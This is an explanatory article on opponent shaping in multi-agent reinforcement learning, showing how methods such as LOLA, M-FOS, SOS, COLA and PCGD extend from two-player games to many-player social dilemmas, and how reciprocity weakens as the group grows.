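# Opponent shaping among many simultaneous learners

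## What opponent shaping is, and what a third player changes

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside each other. An agent that does opponent shaping (a shaper) chooses its behaviour to steer how another agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and showed that two shapers could reach mutual cooperation in a repeated game where ordinary learners end up harming each other. The "opponent" may be a rival or a partner, and the neutral term is "co-player".

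Most of the work since then concerns pairs of learners. Even Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, test their method only on two-player games. Yet the problems that usually motivate the research, such as over-fishing, pollution and arms races, involve many parties adjusting to one another at once. Shaping in such groups depends on a few features that a pair lacks, which are easiest to see by comparison with the two-player case.

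### Policies, gradients and naive learners

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent may face. The policy's parameters, a list of numbers usually written θ, determine those probabilities. The list may have five entries for a small game and has millions for a large neural network. The agent's return, V, is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. When two agents play, each one's return depends on both policies, so agent 1's return is V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

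Gradient learning improves a policy in small steps. For each parameter, the agent estimates how much its return would change if that parameter increased slightly. Together, these estimates form the gradient. The agent then moves all its parameters a short distance in the direction of the gradient, plays again with the new policy, and repeats.

A naive learner does this while treating its co-players as fixed. It calculates its slopes as if θ₂ will not change, which is false whenever agent 2 is also learning. Each agent's updates then change the problem the other has to solve. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, count this as one of two main obstacles for agents that learn separately. The other is that many games have several equilibria (combinations of policies from which no player gains by changing alone), and separate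 learners often settle in a bad one.

### Why naive learners defect

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each decide whether to stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other, or to confess, which counts as defecting. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
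| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 gets one point more by defecting. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

In the iterated version, the same two agents play repeatedly and see each other's past moves. Cooperation can now be an equilibrium, because an agent's move may affect what its co-player does in later rounds. The simplest strategy that uses this is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous through his computer tournaments. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, then copies the co-player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and average −1 per round.

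Naive learners seldom learn to cooperate. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p after one's own cooperation and with probability q after one's own defection. Cooperating gives up one point now but raises the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round by p − q, and the co-player's cooperation is worth two points. So cooperating is worthwhile only if 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1. With γ at 0.96, the value in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, p − q must be above roughly 0.52. Against tit-for-tat the gap is 1, so cooperation is clearly worthwhile, but a policy with random starting values rarely responds so strongly. Both agents' gradients therefore tend to point towards defection from the start, and as each agent comes to defect in every situation, it loses any responsiveness it had. Neither has a reason to become more responsive, because the benefit would come through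 the other's learning, which a naive learner ignores.

Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues' pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent defection. The result is not limited to tiny policies. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two naive learners built on Gemma 2, a small language model, against each other, and they also converged to mutual defection.

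### Shaping the co-player's next step

Foerster and colleagues called their remedy LOLA, after the title of their paper. A LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the co-player as it will be after its next update. Agent 1 maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

Here V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their current parameters. Δθ₂ is the change in agent 2's parameters from one naive step, which is its gradient, ∂V₂/∂θ₂, multiplied by its step size η. θ₁ appears twice, once as the policy agent 1 plays and once inside Δθ₂, because the direction in which agent 2 can improve depends on whom it is playing against. Agent 1 can therefore raise its return by playing better against agent 2's current policy or by changing what agent 2 learns next.

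The resulting update consists of the ordinary naive gradient and a shaping term. For small steps, the shaping term is the product of how much agent 1 would gain from a given change in agent 2's parameters and how much agent 1 can cause that change by altering its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains two points whenever agent 2 cooperates instead of defecting, so it has a strong interest in agent 2 learning to cooperate. It can cause that learning by widening the gap p − q in its own policy. Once the gap passes the critical value, agent 2's own self-interested gradient points towards cooperation. Widening the gap to its limit gives tit-for-tat, which LOLA reaches even though reciprocity isn't written into the algorithm.

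In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and 81 per cent of their learned behaviour matched tit-for-tat, compared with about 21 per cent for naive pairs. When one LOLA agent met one naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than learners in a naive pair, and the LOLA agent gained more.

LOLA requires a lot of information about the co-player: its payoffs, its learning rule, and its parameters or an estimate of them. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) also objected that methods of this kind look only a step or so ahead and assume that the co-player is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. Foerster and colleagues wrote out the LOLA rule for two agents and said that the derivation holds for any number.

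### Learning to shape over many episodes

In M-FOS, a method by Lu and colleagues, the shaper learns from experience how a learning co-player reacts, instead of differentiating through the co-player's update. The method treats the problem as a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for one episode, a complete run of the iterated game. The co-player updates its policy after each episode, and the shaper tries to maximise its total reward over many episodes. The shaper can therefore benefit from accepting a low reward in one episode if this changes the co-player's policy in a way that raises the shaper's later rewards enough to make up for it.

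Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified this into a method called SHAPER, which the later multi-player experiments use. A trial is a series of episodes against one learning co-player. The co-player updates its parameters after every episode, while the shaper updates its own only at the end of the trial. Within a trial, the shaper can therefore adapt only through memory, and Khan and colleagues distinguish two things it must remember. It needs the moves of the current episode to reward or punish them, as tit-for-tat does, and a record across episodes to tell how the co-player is changing. A single recurrent network (a neural network with an internal state that carries over from step to step) holds both.

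Opponent shaping methods fall into two families. In gradient-based shaping, the agent calculates its effect on the co-player's next step, while in meta-learned shaping it learns that effect over many trials. Meta-learned shaping needs no access to the co-player's inner workings during play and can plan across a hundred updates. But it requires a great deal of training, and Weis and colleagues object that it divides the world rather artificially into naive learners that update often and shapers that update rarely.

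A longer horizon also made shapers less benign. Against naive learners, M-FOS found a strategy known as extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson identified mathematically in 2012. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes an extortioner as answering defection with defection, but answering cooperation with cooperation only most of the time. The victim's best reply is still to cooperate always, and the extortioner collects most of the gain. Even against a learner that could see the shaper's next policy and had time to find a near-best reply, M-FOS averaged −0.71, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation. The outcome of shaping depends on the shaper's objective. When the researchers instead rewarded M-FOS for the average payoff of both players, it steered its co-players to full cooperation.

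The outcome also depends on whom the shaper meets. In mutual shaping, both agents try to steer each other, so an extorting agent has no passive learner to exploit. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each made its cooperation conditional on the other's, and both adapted by cooperating more. The result also depended on the mix of co-players in training. In the same study, agents that trained only against another learner ended up in mutual defection, while agents that also met a wide variety of fixed strategies came to cooperate. This is the most hopeful finding in the two-player literature, but it is also the one most in doubt for larger groups.

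### Dilemmas for more than two players

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of experiments with people, gives the general definition of an N-player social dilemma, which requires two conditions. Each player must get more by defecting than by cooperating, however many of the others cooperate, and all players must get more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

The standard example is the public goods game. Each of n players either contributes one unit or keeps it. The contributions are multiplied by r and split equally among all n players, including those who kept their unit. If k players contribute, each player receives rk/n, and contributors lose the unit they gave. The game is a dilemma when r lies between 1 and n. A contributor then gets back only r/n of its own unit, so each player does better by keeping it, yet everyone gains r − 1 if all contribute and nothing if no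 one does. For example, suppose there are four players and r = 2. If all contribute, each gains 1. If one keeps its unit, it gains 1.5 and the other three gain 0.5 each. A lone contributor loses 0.5.

With two players and r = 4/3, the public goods game is the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, with the payoffs rescaled and shifted by a constant. That dilemma can be extended to larger groups in more than one way. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which carried shaping experiments beyond two players, used an N-player prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always brings one extra point and each cooperating co-player adds two points, whatever the size of the group. In a public goods game with a fixed r, by contrast, each contribution is worth less to any one co-player as n grows. Results from the two games can therefore differ even when the learning method is the same.

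In a threshold game, cooperation is worthwhile only if at least a set number of players cooperate. Souly and colleagues' snowdrift game has a threshold of one: a single player can clear the road for everyone, those who shovel split a fixed amount of work, and if nobody shovels, all do badly. Their stag hunt needs about half the group, so three of five players must hunt. Three hunters gain 0.6 each and the two who stayed behind gain 3.6, but if only two hunt, each loses 3 and the rest get nothing. A hunter would gain by quitting a party of four but lose by quitting a party of three, because the hunt would then fail. These games do not strictly meet Dawes's first condition, because a player whose cooperation is decisive does better to cooperate. But players seldom know when they are decisive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes of a similar case, voting.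 Taking part is futile if few others do and unnecessary if many do.

All these games give players a reason to free-ride. First-order free-riding means enjoying the good without contributing to it, as the player who gains 1.5 does in the four-player example. Rewarding contributors or punishing defectors can discourage this, but Dawes pointed out that both take resources, which some or all members of the group must supply. This makes second-order free-riding possible, where a player enjoys the cooperation produced by other players' rewards, punishments or shaping without helping to provide them. Even a player who always contributes to the public good can free-ride in this second sense.

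### What a third player changes

Dawes's explanation for leaving two-person experiments out of his review also anticipated the later literature by decades. In a repeated game between two people, he wrote, each can try to shape the other's behaviour by choosing when to cooperate. With three or four people, some of this shaping may remain, but its effectiveness is "clearly diluted". A third player makes four changes that matter for learning agents.

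As the group grows, an agent has less influence on each co-player because it makes up a smaller part of that co-player's environment. This is called dilution of influence. In a pair, agent 2 has only agent 1 to adapt to, but in a group of ten, agent 1 is one of nine agents that agent 2 has to adapt to.

In a public goods game, a player can punish a defector only by ceasing to contribute, which lowers every other member's payoff by the same amount, cooperators included. To punish the defector without harming the cooperators, the player needs a targeted response, meaning a reward or punishment that affects only one chosen co-player.

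With a third player, an agent can leave the shaping to someone else, which is impossible in a pair. If one agent gives up reward to teach a defector to cooperate, everyone in the group benefits.

Several agents may form a shaping coalition, matching their policies to influence the remaining learners more than any of them could alone. They may use that influence to bring about general cooperation or to exploit the learners outside the coalition.

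## The shaping gradient for n players

The LOLA update contains a separate term for each co-player that an agent tries to steer, so it provides a measure of how diluted the agent's influence is. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) derives the update for any number of agents. As the group grows, the shaping term shrinks at different rates in different games, and in some it does not shrink at all.

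### One term for each co-player

With n players, agent i makes the same one-step prediction for every co-player j, Δθⱼ = η · ∂Vⱼ/∂θⱼ, and maximises

Vᵢ(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θᵢ, …, θₙ + Δθₙ).

When the steps are small, their joint effect on agent i's return is roughly the sum of their separate effects. The quantity to maximise is then approximately

Vᵢ + η Σⱼ (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ) · (∂Vⱼ/∂θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the co-players. Each product compares the direction in which agent i would like j to move with the direction in which j is about to move. Differentiating with respect to agent i's own parameters gives its update:

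∂Vᵢ/∂θᵢ + η Σⱼ (∂²Vᵢ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)(∂Vⱼ/∂θⱼ) + η Σⱼ (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂²Vⱼ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ).

The expression starts with the naive gradient. The middle sum is an anticipation term, which adjusts agent i's policy for the learning steps its co-players are about to take. The last sum is the shaping term, which, for each co-player j, multiplies the effect of j's parameters on agent i's return by the effect of agent i's parameters on j's learning step. If either effect is zero, j adds nothing to the sum, because agent i has either no reason to steer j or no means of doing so.

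Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term from their rule to focus on shaping. Letcher and colleagues restored it and based their more stable methods on it.

### An illustration: a smooth public good

Suppose n players each contribute once to a public good, and player i receives f(m) − c(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the player's contribution, c(xᵢ) is its private cost, m is the mean contribution and f(m) is the benefit each player gets. The slope of the benefit is f′, and the rate at which that slope changes is f″.

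An extra unit from any one player raises the mean by 1/n, so it is worth f′/n to each member of the group, including the contributor. A naive co-player weighs this f′/n against its own marginal cost. Player i can alter that calculation only by moving the mean, and one extra unit from i changes the co-player's gradient by f″/n². The shaping term multiplies this by f′/n, which is what the co-player's contribution is worth to i, and by the step size η, and adds up the result over n − 1 co-players:

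shaping term = η(n − 1)f′f″/n³.

Player i's direct benefit from its own extra unit is f′/n. The ratio of the shaping term to this benefit is η(n − 1)f″/n².

With f″ = −10 and η = 0.1, the shaping term is 25 per cent of the direct benefit in a pair, 9 per cent in a group of ten and 1 per cent in a group of a hundred. The influence on any single co-player falls as 1/n², but a larger group has more co-players to influence, so the total falls only about as fast as 1/n.

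The term is negative. A negative f″ means diminishing returns, so each additional unit is worth less as the group contributes more. When a shaper contributes less, its co-players have more to gain from contributing, so they learn to give more and take on more of the burden. With increasing returns, as when contributions approach a threshold, f″ would be positive, and the shaper would contribute more to draw the others in.

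Influence fades here because the benefit depends on the mean. The benefit can instead depend on the total, as with a flood wall that protects each house equally well however many stand behind it. An extra unit is then worth f′ to each player and changes each co-player's gradient by f″, with no division by n. The ratio becomes η(n − 1)f″, which grows with n as long as f″ stays the same. The table compares the two cases, both with η = 0.1. The second case uses a much smaller f″ because f″ there measures curvature per unit of the total.

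| Players | Benefit from the mean, f″ = −10 | Benefit from the total, f″ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −25% | −1% |
| 10 | −9% | −9% |
| 100 | −1% | −99% |

At −99 per cent the small-step approximation is no longer reliable, so the last figure indicates only the trend. Still, the comparison shows that a larger group does not by itself weaken shaping. The strength of shaping depends on how much one player's behaviour changes the others' incentives.

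The public goods game described earlier is linear, with f(m) = rm, so f″ is zero and the shaping term vanishes at every group size, even with two players. Each unit a co-player contributes changes its own payoff by r/n − 1, whatever anyone else gives, so no one-off contribution can change what it learns. An agent can shape others in this game only through repeated play with conditional policies such as tit-for-tat. Agent i's parameters then include its responses to j's past actions, and those responses change j's gradient.

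### LookAhead, SOS and what they guarantee

Letcher and colleagues wrote all n updates as one equation. Stack the players' naive gradients into a single list, ξ. Let Hₒ be the matrix whose block in row i and column j is ∂²Vᵢ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, the effect of j's parameters on i's gradient, with zeros on the diagonal. Let χ be the list of the players' shaping sums, without the factor η. The LOLA direction for the whole group is then

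(I + ηHₒ)ξ + ηχ,

where I is the identity matrix. (Letcher and colleagues have minus signs in place of the plus signs because their players minimise losses.)

The equation shows a weakness of LOLA, which can push the group away from an equilibrium it has already reached. At a fixed point, no player can gain by a small change of its own, so every naive gradient is zero and ξ is zero, but χ need not be zero. In the public good above, each player's shaping term at the equilibrium still points towards contributing less, even though its naive gradient is zero.

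Dropping χ leaves (I + ηHₒ)ξ, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead and trace to work from 2010, before LOLA. A LookAhead agent anticipates its co-players' next steps but treats them as beyond its control. It stays at fixed points but loses the ability to encourage cooperation.

Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), lies between the two. Its direction is (I + ηHₒ)ξ + pηχ, where p is between 0 and 1. Two rules set p at each step. If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead direction, p falls enough to keep the combined step pointing broadly the same way as LookAhead. Near a fixed point, p also falls with the square of the size of ξ, so shaping fades out as the learners settle.

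Letcher and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, LookAhead and SOS converge to a stable fixed point if the players start close enough to it and take small enough steps. Roughly, a fixed point is stable if small disturbances do not drive naive learners further away from it. They also proved that both methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction of escape. The results require smooth payoffs and exclude certain degenerate fixed points. LOLA has no such guarantee, even for two players.

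These results hold for n players, but only near a fixed point, and they don't specify how small the steps must be or how that limit changes with n. They also assume that everyone uses the same method. In SOS, a single value of p applies to the whole group and depends on every player's gradient, so the theorem doesn't cover a lone SOS agent among naive learners. Convergence also doesn't imply cooperation. LookAhead has the same local guarantee as SOS, yet LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

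SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat in that game, about as well as LOLA agents, but all of Letcher and colleagues' experiments had two players. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that builds on the SOS formula and is also limited to two players.

### When everyone shapes

When LOLA agents play each other, none of the co-players is naive, so every prediction in the sum is wrong, and the number of wrong predictions grows with the size of the group.

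Letcher and colleagues showed the possible damage in what they call the tandem game. Two people ride a tandem facing opposite directions. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but their efforts must roughly cancel for the bicycle to move smoothly. If they pedal with forces x and y, one rider loses (x + y)² − 2x and the other loses (x + y)² − 2y. At the stable fixed points x + y = 1, and the average loss is zero. Two LOLA riders each push harder because they predict that the other will give way, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". With a step size of 0.1, LOLA riders had an average loss of 4/9 over 300 runs, while SOS riders reached zero.

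Extending the game to n players, as a further illustration, shows how the problem can grow. Let each player lose the square of the group's total effort, minus twice its own effort. The total at the fixed points is still 1, but LOLA players can settle only where it equals

[1 − 2η(n − 1)] / [1 − 4η(n − 1)].

At η = 0.1, this is 4/3 for two players and 3 for three. With three players, the average loss is 7 instead of 1/3, and with four or more, efforts grow without limit at this step size. The step size enters only through η(n − 1), because each player adds up its attempts to steer all the others, and in this game those attempts do not weaken as the group grows. LookAhead still finds the fixed points, but only while η(n − 1) is below 1/2, so larger groups need smaller steps.

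The smooth public good has the same fault in a milder form. Naive players contribute until their marginal cost equals their marginal private benefit, f′/n, which is too little because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. If all the players use LOLA, they stop even sooner, when marginal cost reaches 67 per cent of that benefit in a pair, 90 per cent in a group of ten and 99 per cent in a group of a hundred. Each contributes less to make the others contribute more, which leaves the whole group worse off. Dilution of influence is good for global welfare in this game because it keeps contributions closer to the naive level.

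One possible remedy is for agents to predict each other correctly. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its co-players are ordinary LOLA agents, a third-order agent assumes that they are second-order agents, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent's prediction matches what the others do. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that the updates converge only for small steps. In the two-player tandem game with a step size of 0.1, their measure of inconsistency fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order. With a step size of 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072. In the n-player version above, the predictions converge only when η(n − 1) is below 3/8, which at a step size of 0.1 allows four players but not five.

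Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, avoids the endless regress by training neural networks to produce updates that agree with each other. It found consistent updates in several games where the higher orders of LOLA diverged. But they proved that even consistent shapers can leave a stable fixed point, so wrong predictions cannot fully explain the arrogant behaviour. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff when they assumed large learning steps, and defected when they assumed small ones. Willi and colleagues studied only pairs and left larger groups to future work.

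### Influence through a third player

The LOLA sum contains only direct influence. Agent i can also affect a third player, k, by way of j: its policy changes what j learns, j's new policy changes k's gradient, and k's next step changes agent i's return. One such route contributes

η² (∂Vᵢ/∂θₖ)(∂²Vₖ/∂θₖ∂θⱼ)(∂²Vⱼ/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ)

to agent i's update. It takes two rounds of learning, so it carries η² where direct shaping carries η. LOLA looks only one step ahead and treats the co-players' steps as simultaneous, so this route does not appear in its update.

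The omission can matter even when the step size is small, because the number of indirect routes grows quickly with n. Agent i can influence n − 1 co-players directly, but there are (n − 1)(n − 2) routes that pass through an intermediary. In the smooth public good, each link is weak, and the indirect routes together amount to 8 per cent of the direct shaping term at n = 10 and 1 per cent at n = 100. They oppose the direct term because if i gives less, j gives more, and k then gives less. When the benefit depends on the total, as in the right-hand column of the table, the indirect routes reach 98 per cent of the direct term at n = 100 and almost cancel it.

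The small-step approximation also drops three-way interactions, in which the value of j's move depends on what k does at the same time. These matter most in threshold games. If a hunt needs two more hunters, j's decision to join is worth nothing to the others unless k also joins. The separate effects of j and k therefore add up to zero, although their joint effect may be large.

The indirect routes return when a player looks more than one learning step ahead. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studied the extreme case, in which a leader anticipates its followers' complete response instead of one learning step. With several followers, that response is the Nash equilibrium they reach among themselves once the leader has acted.

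If the smooth public good has f″ = −10 and a private cost whose slope rises by 1 per unit, a leader that withholds one unit eventually gets 0.71 units more from a single follower, 0.47 from nine followers together and 0.09 from ninety-nine. The one-step calculation gave ratios of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. A patient shaper therefore loses much less of its influence as the group grows from two to ten than the LOLA term suggests, although both measures are small at a hundred. The followers must have time to adjust, so Fiez and colleagues' convergence results require the leader to learn more slowly than the followers. The analysis also has only one leader, which leaves out mutual shaping, though Fiez and colleagues note that the leader can stand for several cooperating agents.

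### Keeping only the pairs

A practical method for many players can keep only some of the interactions between them. *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent* (Ma, Letcher et al., 2021) keeps those between pairs and drops the rest. Its method, PCGD, extends the two-player algorithm introduced in *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019). At each step, the two-player algorithm replaces the game with a simple local approximation that includes the interaction between the players' moves and a penalty for large moves. Both players then move to the Nash equilibrium of this approximation.

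A full extension to n players would have to include interactions among three players, four players and so on up to n. Merely deciding whether the resulting equations have a solution is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. With pairs alone, the equations are linear and standard software solves them quickly. In the notation used above, the PCGD step is

η(I − ηHₒ)⁻¹ξ = η(I + ηHₒ + η²Hₒ² + …)ξ.

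The first two terms of the series make up LookAhead. Later terms add reactions to reactions, including those that pass through other players. No term contains the shaping list χ. Willi and colleagues proved that the series for Schäfer and Anandkumar's two-player method yields higher-order LookAhead, not higher-order LOLA as Schäfer and Anandkumar had written. The n-player series has the same form. PCGD is therefore not opponent shaping, because its agents anticipate one another without trying to steer one another.

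Ma and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, PCGD converges to a suitable equilibrium when it starts nearby, and that the players need not take smaller steps when competition between them is strong. Only the curvature of each player's own payoff and the part of the interaction in which the players' interests coincide limit the step size. In a four-player example made up only of zero-sum pairs, PCGD converges at every step size. Ma and colleagues state the theorem for local Nash equilibria, but their proof also requires the equilibrium to be stable in roughly Letcher and colleagues' sense, and some Nash equilibria are not.

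Ma and colleagues tested PCGD in two four-player games. In Snake, four snakes compete for fruit and try to make each other crash. In the soccer game, each player defends its own goal on an eight-by-eight grid and can score in any of the other three. They trained four agents together with PCGD and four with each of three other methods: naive gradient learning and two techniques for stabilising it, extragradient and symplectic gradient adjustment. They then ran games that mixed PCGD agents with agents from one rival method, in ratios of one to three, two to two and three to one. The PCGD agents won more than twice as often as their rivals, even when one of them faced three agents that had trained together.

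A third experiment simulated an electricity market with three learning generators on a six-node grid. The generators earned similar profits under all the methods, but PCGD reached those profits much faster than naive learning and extragradient, and slightly faster than symplectic gradient adjustment. The speedup held in wall-clock time as well as in training steps, because the extra algebra took little time compared with simulating the market.

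These experiments show that anticipating co-players' moves is computationally practical and useful with four agents in competitive games, but they offer little evidence about cooperation. Ma and colleagues did not compare PCGD with LOLA or SOS, did not test a standard social dilemma, and say they do not know how the method affects the social good. Both LookAhead and the original two-player algorithm lead to defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so there is little reason to expect PCGD to produce cooperation. Ma and colleagues also warn that keeping only pairwise interactions may be inadequate where higher-order interactions are strong.

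### Cost and noise

One shaper in a group of n agents must predict n − 1 co-players. If everyone shapes, the group needs n(n − 1) predictions for every round of updates, which is 90 for ten agents compared with 2 for a pair. This is manageable when the payoffs have an exact formula, but agents usually have to estimate the derivatives by playing or simulating many games.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to estimate how much computation that might take. Its method, POLA, is a variant of LOLA that limits how far an agent's behaviour may change in one update, instead of how far its parameters may move. The paper gives a version for n agents but does not test it. In that version, the shaper repeatedly adjusts its own policy, and after each adjustment it simulates every co-player's learning separately, with new games for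 each.

For the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Zhao and colleagues used 200 adjustments per update. Each adjustment took two batches of 2,000 games to simulate the co-player's learning and a third to evaluate the result, for a total of 1.2 million simulated games per update. With ten agents and the same settings, each adjustment would take 19 batches, so one shaper would need 7.6 million games per update. If all ten agents shaped, they would need 76 million in total.

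Memory is also a limit, because the shaper must store its co-players' simulated learning steps to differentiate through them. When Zhao and colleagues simulated more steps for a single co-player in a coin-collecting game, cooperation did not become more reliable. They suspected this was because the extra steps forced them to use smaller batches, which made the estimates noisier. Adding co-players also adds steps to store, so larger groups would face the same trade-off.

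Policies also grow with the number of players. An agent that remembers only the last round needs 5 table entries in a pair but 1,025 in a group of ten, one for each combination of past moves and one for the start. Neural networks avoid this growth, but LOLA is less reliable with them. Zhao and colleagues varied the multiplier in a two-player public goods game and recorded how often agents cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. With tables, LOLA agents always did. With neural networks, they did so 97 per cent of the time at a multiplier of 1.6, 41 per cent at 1.33 and only 3 per cent at 1.1, while POLA agents stayed at 99 per cent or above. These tests used exact derivatives, so noise cannot explain LOLA's failures. The results suggest that LOLA with neural networks is fragile when contributors get back little of what they give. In a public goods game with a fixed multiplier, a larger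 group reduces that return.

Where a shaper's influence shrinks as the group grows, it also becomes harder to estimate from noisy games. In the smooth public good, a shaper's effect on one co-player's gradient is proportional to 1/n², while the error in an estimate of that effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If games are equally noisy in large and small groups, keeping the same relative accuracy takes a number of games proportional to n⁴. Estimating the influence on just one co-player would then take 625 times as many games with ten players as with two.

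## How reciprocity weakens as the group grows

Two-player shapers often succeed by learning some form of reciprocity, usually tit-for-tat, so what shaping can do in a group depends partly on what reciprocity can do there. We can study this without any learning algorithm by using game theory to work out when a self-interested player among reciprocators does better by cooperating than by defecting. The illustrative examples below assume that every player sees every past move and, unless stated otherwise, that the discount factor γ is 0.96, as in Foerster and colleagues' experiments.

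### Permanent punishment

The harshest form of reciprocity is permanent punishment, which game theorists call the grim trigger. All players contribute until somebody defects, and after that nobody contributes again. In the public goods game, a player who keeps to this earns r − 1 in every round. A player who defects keeps its unit and still gets its share of the other contributions, r(n − 1)/n, but earns nothing from then on. Cooperating is worthwhile if (r − 1)/(1 − γ) is at least r(n − 1)/n, which rearranges to

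γ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

Group size alone does not prevent reciprocity. With r = 1.5, the lowest discount factor that sustains it is 0.33 in a pair and 0.63 in a group of ten, and never exceeds 0.67 in a group of any size.

In some games, cooperation is easier to sustain in a larger group. In Souly and colleagues' N-player prisoner's dilemma, where each cooperating co-player adds two points and defecting adds one, the requirement is γ ≥ 1/(2(n − 1)). This falls from 0.5 for a pair to 0.06 for a group of ten, because a defector still gains only one point but loses the cooperation of nine co-players. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) designed a game in which the requirement is the same at every group size, and they point to standard models of competing firms in which it falls as the number of firms grows.

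These conditions show only that cooperation can last once everyone has adopted it. A player who doesn't know whether the others will follow the grim trigger or always defect takes a risk by cooperating first, and benefits in later rounds only if all the others cooperate too. If each co-player independently follows the grim trigger with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p to the power n − 1. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's formula gives the lowest p at which cooperating is the better choice. For a group version of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, that minimum is 0.04 in a pair, 0.20 in a group of three, 0.70 in a group of ten and 0.97 in a group of a hundred.

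Under permanent punishment, one accidental defection also ends cooperation for good. If each player defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average in a pair, 10 in a group of ten and fewer than two in a group of a hundred. Learning agents are especially prone to such accidents because they explore, meaning they sometimes try an action that currently looks worse.

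A shorter punishment solves part of this problem. A player using win-stay lose-shift cooperates if everyone made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After one defection, the whole group defects for a round and then starts cooperating again. The defector gains 1 − r/n and then loses r − 1, so for very patient players the threat deters defection if r is at least 2n/(n + 1), as Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) report in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. With r = 1.5, one round of punishment is enough only for groups of up to three, but three rounds would be enough for a group of any size. But every member still has to react to a single defection, and the punishment lowers everyone's payoff.

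### Proportional tit-for-tat

A gentler strategy is proportional tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its co-players who cooperated in the previous round. With one co-player, this is ordinary tit-for-tat. If six of nine co-players cooperated, the player cooperates with probability two-thirds. In a large group, a single defection doesn't end cooperation, but it also brings little punishment.

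Take the payoffs from Souly and colleagues' game again. Suppose that m of a player's n − 1 co-players use proportional tit-for-tat and the others never change what they do. If the player cooperates in one more round, each of the m reciprocators becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round, by 1/(n − 1). That produces m/(n − 1) extra acts of cooperation on average. The reciprocators then respond to each other. Each has m − 1 reciprocators among its own co-players, so the extra cooperation shrinks by a factor of (m − 1)/(n − 1) in every later round. Each extra act is worth two points to the player, and the discounted total is

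2γm / (n − 1 − γ(m − 1)).

Cooperating costs one point, so it pays if this return is above 1.

| Players | Return when one co-player reciprocates | Reciprocators needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 35 |

One reciprocator is enough in a pair but not quite enough in a group of three. In the two-player calculation, a player's last move had to change its co-player's probability of cooperating by at least 0.52. A reciprocator with two co-players divides its response between them, so each can change that probability by only 0.5.

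In large groups, the share of reciprocators needed to make cooperation worthwhile for the rest settles at about 35 per cent. One shaper playing proportional tit-for-tat is therefore not enough, but a sizeable minority is. This makes cooperation in a large group hard to start in this game, but easy to sustain once enough players reciprocate, because the incentive then becomes very strong. If all nine co-players in a group of ten reciprocate, a player who gives up one point gets back about 13.

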